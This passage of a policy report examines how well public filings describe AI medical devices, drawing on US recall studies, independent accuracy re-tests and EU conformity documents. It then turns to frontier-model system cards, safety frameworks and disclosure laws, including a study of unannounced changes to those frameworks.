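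Li's team looked for signs that problems pass along these chains. A device whose predicate had a report of harm or malfunction was about nine times as likely, at any given time, to get its own first report (hazard ratio 9.2, confidence interval 4.7 to 18). The team calls this analysis exploratory, and inherited faults are only one possible explanation. Products that many hospitals use generate more reports, and their successors probably sell well too. Some companies may also report problems more diligently than others, which would affect both the device and its predicate.

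The predicate argument best supports a new reader study when the algorithm or the way doctors use it changes substantially, and a randomised trial when software takes over work that a doctor used to do, as in MASAI. It doesn't justify an outcome trial for every new version.

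## Whether later evidence bears out what the filings say

If limited evidence in a filing matters, signs of trouble should appear after the device goes on sale. Recalls and reports of harm are the easiest signs to count. Testing the product again on new patients takes more work but can detect errors that nobody reported.

### Recalls of 950 devices

A company can sometimes correct a recalled product, for example with a software update, instead of taking it off the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled. They counted 182 recall events, but each pairing of a recall number and a device was one event, so a single fault in a family of scanners could count several times.

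Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This could partly reflect how recently many of the AI devices were cleared, because a device cleared a year ago can only have had an early recall. The team's survival estimates, which allow for different lengths of follow-up, also show that recalls are most frequent in the first year. They estimate that companies recall 3.4% of devices within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The yearly rate therefore falls from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% in the next two and less than 1% in the two after that.

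To code validation, the team used the FDA summaries and classed each device as having no validation, validation on a retrospective dataset, or a prospective trial. A device counted as unvalidated if its company had run a study but left it out of the summary. The team then estimated the odds of any recall, adjusting for clearance year and medical specialty:

| Feature | Odds ratio for recall | 95% confidence interval |
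|---|---|---|
| No reported validation | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Publicly traded manufacturer | 5.9 | 2.4 to 14.6 |

If companies recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean they recalled about 8% of devices without it, with an interval of 5% to 13%. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation also averaged more recalls, 3.4 compared with about two. The standard deviation was 5.1, so a few devices with many recalls probably account for much of that difference.

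Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Or the difference may arise because large publicly traded companies sell many of the big machines, such as scanners, which have more parts that can fail. The team's model did not separate machines from standalone software.

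### Machines and standalone software

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did separate them. They used the 903 devices from the audit by Windecker and colleagues. Companies had recalled 43 of those devices.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Documents state that there was no clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
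| Documents leave it unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with equipment | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate of the others, much as in Lee's study. But devices with physical equipment had nearly six times the recall rate of standalone software. Scanners are physical equipment and make no diagnosis, so they could have both more gaps in their summaries and more recalls, even if no clinical study would have prevented those recalls.

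Ren's team adjusted for this and more than 30 other features. The hazard ratio for recall was 4.45 for devices with equipment (credible interval 1.92 to 10.66) but only 1.39 for those with unclear study information (0.84 to 3.52). The researchers still conclude that missing information goes with a higher risk of recall, under a lenient rule that required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

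But 1.39 may be too low, because the model also adjusted for adverse-event reports and safety notices. If poor testing leads to faults, and faults lead first to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for the reports hides part of the effect. With only 43 recalls, the method also pulls weak estimates towards no effect. A modest link between missing evidence and recalls seems likely, but Lee's 2.8 probably overstates how much the missing evidence itself contributes.

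### Grease, batteries and flipped images

The reasons for recalls also make it doubtful that more clinical testing would have prevented most of them. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 40 of 691 devices a total of 113 times. (Their discussion gives 39 devices and 111 recalls, and the recalls in their table total 112.) Five devices accounted for more than half of the recalls, and one of them had 27.

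Some faults were mechanical. Lubricating grease caused artefacts on head scans, a locking mechanism prevented scanning, and a probe handle could crack. Lin's team attributed 75% of the recalls to software, but many of these involved ordinary software faults, such as programs that failed to start on time, lost data, or displayed another patient when a doctor compared scans. Only a few of the 40 descriptions, such as "low sensitivity", could plausibly concern the accuracy of the AI itself. Even an apparent diagnostic error could have another cause. In one case, weak reagent packs produced false negatives.

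These faults appear in counts of AI recalls because the FDA's list includes whole machines with an AI feature, and a recall for any part of the machine counts. Lee's team classed 109 of its 182 events as diagnostic or measurement errors, but these may not all have come from an algorithm's wrong output, because an image that software displays back to front can also lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Errors that leave no record

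Lin and colleagues also found 489 adverse-event reports for 36 of the 691 devices. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm, but it can be a warning sign. Companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices (39%), compared with 4% of the rest.

Many faults never reach the FDA's adverse-event database. In Ren's data, 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no report there, and 22 of those 29 had no European safety notice either. The researchers matched records by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches. Still, if faults serious enough for a recall often go unreported, lesser faults are probably reported even less often.

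The database also doesn't record how often people use each product. Ten reports would be one per 1,000 scans if a program had read 10,000 scans, but one per 100,000 if it had read a million.

An AI error that nobody notices can't appear in the database. Suppose a program leaves a small tumour unmarked and the radiologist misses it too. If another doctor finds the cancer 18 months later, nobody may think to check what the program did with the old scan. The reporting system has a code for incorrect output, but it can be used only if someone recognises the error. According to Lin's team, AI devices have lower rates of recalls and adverse events than other 510(k) devices, such as implants. This could be because they are safer, or because a missed tumour is harder to trace to a device than a broken implant is.

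### Eight retinal products on the same images

For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 manufacturers to submit software that detects retinal damage caused by diabetes. Eight agreed. The team ran their software on 1.2 million images from consecutive screening appointments in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. None of the manufacturers had used these images for training or could see the human grades, which served as the reference standard.

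| Product | Sensitivity for disease needing referral | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 16.9% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 39.8% | 26.1% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 18.5% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 44.0% | 22.1% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 39.4% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 47.0% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

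(The figures leave out appointments where the human graders could not grade the images.)

The English screening programme expects human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Remidio was the only software to meet both standards. Rudnicka and colleagues consider a lower specificity acceptable because the software would only select images for people to grade. The graders' workload would depend heavily on the software, since MONA would send them 23% of appointments and NEC 74%.

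All eight products did well on proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form of the disease, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. They flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases. Most of the variation came from mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, for which sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. Sensitivity also differed by age. MONA's was 90% in patients under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over.

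The researchers point out that the 17 manufacturers who did not take part may have expected worse results. If so, the average product on the market could be weaker than these eight.

Rudnicka's team does not compare each result with the manufacturer's own figure for the same product, and products sold only in Europe usually have no public summary that gives one. A rough comparison is possible with AEYE-DS, a retinal product that was not in the London test. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% in the first of its three pivotal trials. The positive predictive value was 60%, at a prevalence of 12.3%. Prevalence in London was almost the same, at about 12.5% of gradable appointments, but the highest positive predictive value there was 47%, and no product matched AEYE-DS on both sensitivity and specificity.

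This doesn't prove that AEYE-DS would have done worse in London than in its trial. The two studies defined the disease differently, and Rudnicka's team counted an image as positive if the software could not assess it. The trial's sensitivity is also based on only 57 patients with the disease, of whom the software detected 53, whereas London had 24,479 cases needing referral.

A product can also have more than one legitimate accuracy figure. Six of the eight products had a second approved threshold, at which they gave fewer false alarms but detected less disease. A published sensitivity is therefore of little use to a hospital that doesn't know which threshold the company used.

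### One mammography program, three machines

Blum, Morant and colleagues tested iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). They first applied one threshold to all the images and then chose the best threshold for each mammography machine.

| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity, shared threshold (95% interval) | Specificity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
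|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% (82% to 96%) | 76.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% (70% to 99%) | 77.6% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% (48% to 81%) | 95.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |

The program gave Philips images much lower scores. For cancers found at screening, the median score was 28 out of 100 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the other two. Lowering the threshold recovered only four of the 12 missed Philips cancers. With only 35 cancers, the exact loss is uncertain, but the Philips and Siemens intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

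The program's licence covered all three machines. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no detailed account of the images. Blum and colleagues suspect that the program was trained on too few Philips images, though differences in image processing could also be responsible. The screening programme could have foreseen the problem if it had been given a list of the machines used in training and testing, with results for each.

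The test was harder than normal use because the program worked alone, whereas iCAD intends it as an aid to radiologists. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same cancers on which they then measured performance, which made the test too easy.

### Lung nodules and chest X-rays

A Japanese study, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026), compared two products on 353 lung nodules and masses in 102 patients. Fujifilm's program found 89.2% of them and Plusman's found 80.2%, while the two radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3%. The programs also raised more false alarms, with 5.3 and 8.0 per scan against 1.6 and 3.6 for the radiologists. The routine scans had 5 mm slices, which can make small nodules harder to detect. Six patients had 138 of the nodules, so the results depend heavily on a few unusual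 cases.

Another commercial program did better on Japanese screening scans. According to *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection*, it found 96 of 100 nodules, though only 24% of its marks were correct. All 43 patients had lung cancer, so the result is little evidence of how the program would perform on healthy people who attend screening.

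*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examines an FDA-cleared program in use at Massachusetts General Hospital. In 340 of 650 scans (52%), the program's output differed from the radiologist's report about a nodule that could affect treatment. These differences included wrong sizes and locations, so the 52% isn't an error rate for detection. It may also be too high, because the researchers generally defined such nodules as 6 mm or larger, yet two of their examples are missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. The article doesn't name the product, so other hospitals can't compare the result with its filing.

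The choice of reference standard can change a product's sensitivity even more than a change of hospital. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), Basar, Seker and colleagues tested hChestXR on X-rays from 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its sensitivity ranged from 64% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) to 91% for fractures. The researchers used CT scans to confirm each abnormality, but counted it only if radiologists could also see it on the X-ray.

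*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to compare two unnamed products. One was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific. The rule excluded 1,592 of the 3,573 abnormalities found on CT. A program that detected 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 80% under this rule but 44% against CT. The 80% figure is a fair measure of how well the program reads X-rays, but the 44% figure matters more to a patient who wants to know whether a clear result rules out disease.

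### Predicting performance at a new hospital

A public summary is a reasonable guide to how a product will perform at a new hospital if it describes tests with patients, machines and disease severity similar to the hospital's own, and gives the threshold used. The retinal results suggest that detection of advanced disease carries over to new sites better than detection of mild disease or the rate of false alarms. Most summaries lack the details needed to make this comparison, so a hospital can rarely tell whether the published accuracy applies to it.

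The severity of the test cases alone can greatly change the result. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, a program read X-rays of patients lying down and detected 97% of large collapsed lungs, 45% of small ones, and 61% overall. If 80% of the cases had been large, the same program would have detected about 87%. A company could therefore report 87% and a hospital could measure 61% even if nothing was wrong with the software or either test.

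A careful test on old images may not settle which threshold a program should use, even when the images come from the health service that will use it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google program that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When researchers connected it to live screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough from the earlier images that the threshold needed resetting.

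We can't estimate from these re-tests how much accuracy a typical product loses at a new hospital. They cover only a few products, some of them unnamed, and a surprising failure may be easier to publish than an uneventful success. To measure the loss, researchers would have to choose products at random and test each one with the threshold and definition of disease used in its filing.

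## European conformity documents and what they disclose

European Union law requires a company to document how it tested a medical device. Most of these documents go to the body that certifies the product and to national authorities, so a hospital choosing between products sees only some of them.

### Six documents behind a CE mark

A manufacturer that puts the CE mark on a product declares that the product meets EU law. For medical devices, the main law is the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced an older directive in May 2021. The regulation has four main risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

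A manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body for any product in class IIa or above. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, but for most class IIa and IIb products it has to examine the technical files for only a sample of the manufacturer's products. A large manufacturer can therefore sell a CE-marked product whose test results no outsider has yet read. Some older products have had even less scrutiny. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) identified 16 products for analysing lung nodules that were on sale in January 2025. Six still relied on the old directive, and two of those were in class I, where a company could generally declare its software compliant without a notified body.

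| Document | Who writes it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Manufacturer | Notified body and national authorities |
| Clinical evaluation report | Manufacturer | Notified body and national authorities |
| Certificate | Notified body | Anyone can look up its main details |
| Declaration of conformity | Manufacturer | Authorities and importers; others if the manufacturer shares it |
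| Instructions for use | Manufacturer | Users, and usually anyone who visits the company's website |
| Summary of safety and clinical performance | Manufacturer, with validation by the notified body | Anyone, but only for implantable and class III devices |

The technical documentation is the nearest equivalent of an FDA submission. It covers the design, the risk analysis and the results of software testing, both in-house and in a real or simulated clinical setting. Outsiders are less likely to obtain it than an FDA submission. The FDA has released redacted submissions for about a dozen AI devices under the Freedom of Information Act. Notified bodies are typically private companies, so freedom-of-information laws generally don't cover the copies they hold.

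This file includes the clinical evaluation report, in which the manufacturer presents the clinical evidence, including its own studies and the published literature, and argues that the benefits outweigh the risks. The manufacturer may also use data from an equivalent device, much as a US company relies on a predicate, but the two products must be similar, including in their software algorithms. Of the six documents, this report would give a hospital the most information about how the manufacturer tested the product on patients.

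The certificate and the declaration of conformity contain no test results. A certificate identifies the products it covers, the notified body and the expiry date. In the declaration, the manufacturer takes sole responsibility for compliance and gives the product's risk class. A buyer can use them to check that a notified body was involved, but not to judge how well the product works.

For most AI devices, the instructions for use are the most informative official document that the public can read. They must state the intended patients, the performance characteristics, the known risks and any situations in which doctors should not use the device. A manufacturer with a website must also publish the safety and performance information there. But the regulation doesn't define a minimum for "performance characteristics", so a company can comply without giving the size of its test set or separate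 results for women and men.

The summary of safety and clinical performance comes closest to an FDA summary. It condenses the clinical evaluation into language that users can follow, but few AI products are required to have one. For example, the ten lung-nodule products certified under the current regulation are all in class IIa or IIb, which exempts them.

### EUDAMED since May 2026

EUDAMED is the European Commission's database of medical devices. Four of its six modules became mandatory on May 28, 2026, as the Austrian regulator BASG announced in *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025). They cover companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and market surveillance, though only authorities can use the market surveillance module. Manufacturers must now register a new device before first placing it on the market, according to Morgan Lewis' *Date set for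 mandatory application of European database on medical devices* (2025). Registration was previously voluntary.

When the law firm Osborne Clarke published *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025), the Eudamed modules for clinical studies and serious incident reports were still to come. An outsider would learn the most about how a device performs from these two modules. But even the clinical-study module may contain little about AI software, because testing a program on stored scans may not legally count as a "clinical investigation".

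A product may be on the market even if it is missing from EUDAMED. *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), from the Irish regulator HPRA, notes that transition periods apply. A search can also fail if the company registered the product under another name.

EUDAMED has no equivalent of the FDA's list of AI devices. The registration data required by the Medical Device Regulation include the trade name, risk class, a product-category code and critical warnings, but not whether the device uses AI. Researchers therefore rely on private lists to count AI products. The most widely used is the Health AI Register, which grew out of a list of radiology products at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The register is much less useful for specialties other than radiology, so nobody can calculate the kind of percentages for Europe that auditors calculate from the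 FDA's list.

### Fourteen products and 55 questions

The most detailed audit of public documents in Europe is *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, by Jana Fehr and colleagues. In January 2023 they selected all 14 class IIb products on the Radboud list, made by 13 companies. They searched company websites, EUDAMED and open-access journal articles with at least one author from the company. Fehr then answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information, half a point for partial information and none if it was missing.

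The scores ranged from 6.4% for SenseCare Lung Pro, a Chinese program for chest CT, to 60.9% for Vara, a German program for breast screening. The median was 29.1%. The main gaps were:

- **Training data.** Seven products had no public information at all. Three had the years of data collection and five had sample sizes.
- **Test results.** Ten products had performance results. Five had at least partial results by demographic group and four had results by site. Only Vara's maker compared imaging equipment from different manufacturers.
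- **Limits on use.** Half of the products had no warning about patients or settings for which the evidence was weak. None had warnings that covered demographic groups, clinical settings and equipment together.
- **Monitoring and harm.** None had a published plan for monitoring bias. One company, Oxipit, discussed the potential harm from a wrong diagnosis and considered it negligible.

All the test results came from journal articles. The ten products with an article scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and the four without one scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. Fehr and colleagues found no clinical validation results anywhere for those four. Public access to test results in Europe therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the company chose to publish a paper.

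Only four of the 14 products were in EUDAMED, and their entries had no documentation of design, development or testing. One of the four, SenseCare Chest DR Pro, had an entry in the field for clinical investigations, which showed that the company had run a study in China and none in the EU. The entry included a reference code for the study but no results. Mandatory registration should by now have added many of the missing products, but it does not require companies to add test results.

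The total scores are harder to interpret than the individual gaps. Judging by the published percentages, about 20 of the 55 questions concerned ethics, including patient consent, data protection and cybersecurity certificates. The answers may matter to a hospital, but they reveal little about accuracy. Without those questions, Vara's score would rise from 60.9% to about 77%.

The search rules also lowered some scores. Fehr and colleagues spent at most ten minutes on each company's website and could easily have missed instructions for use on a separate page. They excluded articles that were behind a paywall or had no company author. If only independent researchers had tested a product, its company would have received no credit for that evidence, although a buyer might trust it more. The team acknowledges that companies may have given regulators and customers information that the public couldn't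 see.

### Published studies of CE-marked products

Reviews of the journal literature include the independent studies that Fehr's team left out. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked products available in 2020. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with 173 products on the market in 2023. The lung-nodule review is narrower but more recent.

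All three reviews sort studies by a six-level scale adapted from a 1991 paper by Fryback and Thornbury. Level 1 covers technical feasibility, and level 2 covers the accuracy of the software on its own. Level 3 covers whether doctors diagnose better with the software, and level 4 covers whether treatment changes. Level 5 covers patients' health, and level 6 covers costs and benefits to society.

| | 2020, all radiology | 2023, all radiology | January 2025, lung nodules |
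|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 | 16 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed study | 36% | 66% | 63% |
| Products with a study at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Studies | 237 | 639 | 60 |
| Studies of standalone accuracy (level 2) | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Studies independent of the company | 49% | 45% | 45% |
| Studies using data from several centres | 30% | 41% | 40% |
| Prospective studies | 19% | 16% | 7% |

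Between 2020 and 2023, the share of products with any published evidence nearly doubled. But because the market grew so much, the number of products without any fell only slightly, from 64 to about 59.

The share of studies that were independent fell from 49% to 45%, a change small enough to be chance, while their number rose from 116 to nearly 290. The company had still funded or helped to write more than half of the studies. Those studies are not necessarily wrong, but a company can decide which results to submit to a journal.

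Antonissen and colleagues found that only one of the 60 lung-nodule studies measured an effect on treatment, and none measured patients' health or costs to society. Only 15 used scans from several manufacturers' machines. This is a serious gap because a mammography program did badly on one of three machines in the Swiss re-test.

Public sources don't always show what a product is certified to do. Antonissen and colleagues sent 16 companies a questionnaire to confirm which functions their software had, and six did not complete it. The team couldn't establish from public sources whether one company's product, JLD-01K, was certified to classify nodules, a basic task in screening.

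### What the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI devices under its rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from its duties for general-purpose models. A device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body and either uses AI as a safety component or is itself an AI system. In practice, this includes most diagnostic software in class IIa and above. The Act adds requirements to two of the documents described earlier.

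The first document is the technical file, which must describe where the training data came from and how people labelled it, how the company tested the system, and how accurate the system is for the specific groups of patients doctors will use it on. Test reports must be dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The file would give authorities and notified bodies much of what auditors found missing from public documents, but the public still wouldn't see it.

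The second is the instructions for use. They must state the accuracy that the company measured. "When appropriate", they must also include the system's performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data. The Act requires these instructions for organisations that use the system, not for the public. However, device law already requires manufacturers to put safety and performance information on their websites, so the new figures should appear there too. Publishing them would probably be the Act's greatest benefit to outside readers, although "when appropriate" lets companies leave out subgroup results in some cases.

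The Act also sets up a public database of high-risk systems, where companies must include their instructions for use. Most medical devices won't be in it. Companies must register systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not products that are high-risk because they fall under device law. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is an exception, because Annex III lists it.

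### The new dates, and a second law still under negotiation

None of these rules applies to devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For devices, this is a one-year delay.

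Many products will not have to comply even then. If a company sells the first unit of a model before August 2, 2028, the rules apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. The company could keep selling an unchanged product without the new instructions, but it may lose this exemption quickly if it updates the algorithm often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, though it isn't clear whether this includes systems for public hospitals.

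The amending law also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those on technical files and instructions for use, where device law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. It would be hard to argue that device law is equivalent on subgroup performance, since it doesn't explicitly require that performance to be reported.

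A bigger change may come from the revision of device law. In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. They apply to products in Section B only if the Commission writes them into later legislation, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

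Parliament supported the same move in March 2026 during negotiations on the amending law, according to Medical Device Network. The national governments in the Council wanted to keep medical devices in Section A, and the trade association MedTech Europe reports that they prevailed. The adopted law moves only machinery. The Commission's proposal to revise device law is still under negotiation, so the law firm Gleiss Lutz was premature in concluding in May that the plan for medical devices would not be implemented.

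Opponents of the proposal include the German Medical Association (2026), which wants the EU either to drop the move or to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into device law. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports a similar warning in September from Germany's association of technical inspection bodies. Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but that doesn't establish what the committee decided about AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. The Council must also agree before the law changes.

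As of early December 2026, medical devices remain fully within the AI Act, and the high-risk rules are due to apply in August 2028. If the Commission's proposed revision passes unchanged, companies might never have to publish subgroup performance under the Act.

### Transpara in two markets

In the United States, the public can read the FDA summaries for Transpara, the mammography program used in the MASAI trial. These summaries cover the standalone tests and the 2020 reader study described earlier.

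In January 2023, EUDAMED listed Transpara with its quality certificates but no test results. Fehr and colleagues noticed that the entry was for a class IIa device under the old directive, while the Radboud list had it in class IIb under the new regulation. Both could have been correct if they referred to different versions, but a hospital would have had trouble telling which version it was being offered.

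Journal articles supply much of what the European conformity documents leave out. Fehr and colleagues found nine open-access papers on Transpara with company authors, more than for any other product in their audit. A reader could learn from these papers that Western populations were overrepresented in the training data, which might explain why the program did less well in an Asian setting. The MASAI trial is also public. European and American readers have equal access to these articles, so the American reader's advantage is the FDA summaries.

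A European hospital can also read the FDA summaries, which may be the best official account of how the program was tested. The hospital has to check that the summaries cover the same version and the same use it plans. The use would differ if the program decided which mammograms get a second reader, as in MASAI. A product sold only in Europe has no FDA summary.

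## What system cards report and what the law requires of them

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and three American states have passed laws on the same models. These laws require developers to disclose some of what they used to publish voluntarily.

### Cards, frameworks and filings

A system card usually comes out the same day as its model. It covers both the model and the safeguards around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A model card is an older, usually shorter format that concentrates on the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of how a model was designed and evaluated.

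Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google has both a model card and the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which serves as a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

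A safety framework is a company's standing policy on dangerous models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that each framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commits the developer to tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what the developer will do if it has. Because the framework comes before the tests and the system card comes after, a reader can compare the two to see whether the card leaves out a test the company had promised.

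A regulatory filing, unlike a card or a framework, goes to an authority that can ask for more evidence or refuse permission.

Until recently, developers published cards only because they had promised to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated a commitment to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published it, so outsiders could not tell what the tests had covered. Google's index now lists a card for the model.

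### What developers must publish, and what only an authority sees

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Such a company must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report, which it can include in a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

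The Act's definition of "catastrophic" covers only incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Tests of how often a model invents facts, or how it responds to a teenager with an eating disorder, fall outside that definition, and a company can leave them out of its card without violating the Act. The report must list the languages that the model supports, but the Act does not require results for each language. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

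New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It too applies to large developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

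| Law | Applies from | Public | For the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report for each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to New York's | Similar to New York's; the independent audits start in 2028 |
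| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | Summary of training content; shortened framework and model report where needed | Technical documentation on request; full framework and model report; serious incidents |

Unlike system cards, the Illinois audits could give outsiders a check by people who have seen the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as third-party verification of a developer's claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It describes four levels of assurance, and no current audit exceeds the lowest. At the second level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An annual audit at the lowest level would give readers much less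 assurance than the word "audit" suggests, so the Illinois auditors' access will matter more than how often they visit.

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

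Like the FDA, the AI Office gets the full file, while the public gets a shorter document. But it does not authorise the model, so a published summary doesn't mean that an official has found the evidence sufficient.

### Frameworks that change between cards

If a company drops a promised test from its framework, its next system card can omit that test and still match the framework. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office. As Zhu points out, neither requires the company to identify each change when it explains the revision.

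Zhu collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the scope of a test or the strength of an obligation, then compared each material change with the company's account of the revision. If the company mentioned a commitment without saying how it had changed, Zhu labelled the change "partially announced".

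Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 30% of material changes at all, and the figure rises to 64% (confidence interval 59% to 69%) when partially announced changes are included. By that second measure, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

These percentages depend on coding by a model from Anthropic's Claude family, which coded all the rows before Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually. No other person coded any. Three fresh runs of the same model agreed closely on whether a change was material, but they could make the same mistakes. Zhu's review moved 46 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", and Zhu treats the direction of these corrections as evidence against bias in the stricter figure. By Zhu's formula, such a move lowers the 30%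 figure and doesn't affect the 64% figure.

Anyone can find a silent change by comparing the two versions, if both are available. Companies often make this easy. Anthropic, for example, has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, five of 61 commitments had materially changed, and the markings showed all five. The version history and changelog together identified only three.

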